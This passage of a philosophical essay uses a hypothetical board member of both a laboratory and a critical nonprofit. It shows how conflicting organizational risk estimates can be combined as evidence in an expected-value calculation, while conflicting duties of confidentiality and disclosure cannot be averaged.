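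Suppose that Nora also sits on the board of a nonprofit that thinks the laboratory is speeding up a dangerous race. The laboratory estimates that its program lowers the risk of catastrophe by 1 in 1,000, and the nonprofit estimates that the program raises it by the same amount. If membership entitled her to use an organization's figure, she would be entitled to use both, and she would have a reason to stay at the laboratory and a reason to leave it. Gold and Sugden's rule that a person can reason as part of only one unit at a time doesn't determine which unit she should choose.

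She can combine the two figures if she treats them as evidence. If she gives the laboratory's figure 60% of the weight and the nonprofit's 40%, she should estimate that the program lowers the risk by 1 in 5,000. Her own chance is then 1 in 50 million, which is worth 160 lives, so a person who maximizes expected value would stay. With equal weights the figures cancel out, and she should take the health job.

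Nora can't average her duties in the same way. The laboratory may require her to keep its test results confidential, while the nonprofit may expect its board members to disclose anything relevant to its campaign. If she can't meet both obligations, she may have to leave one of the organizations, whichever estimate she believes.
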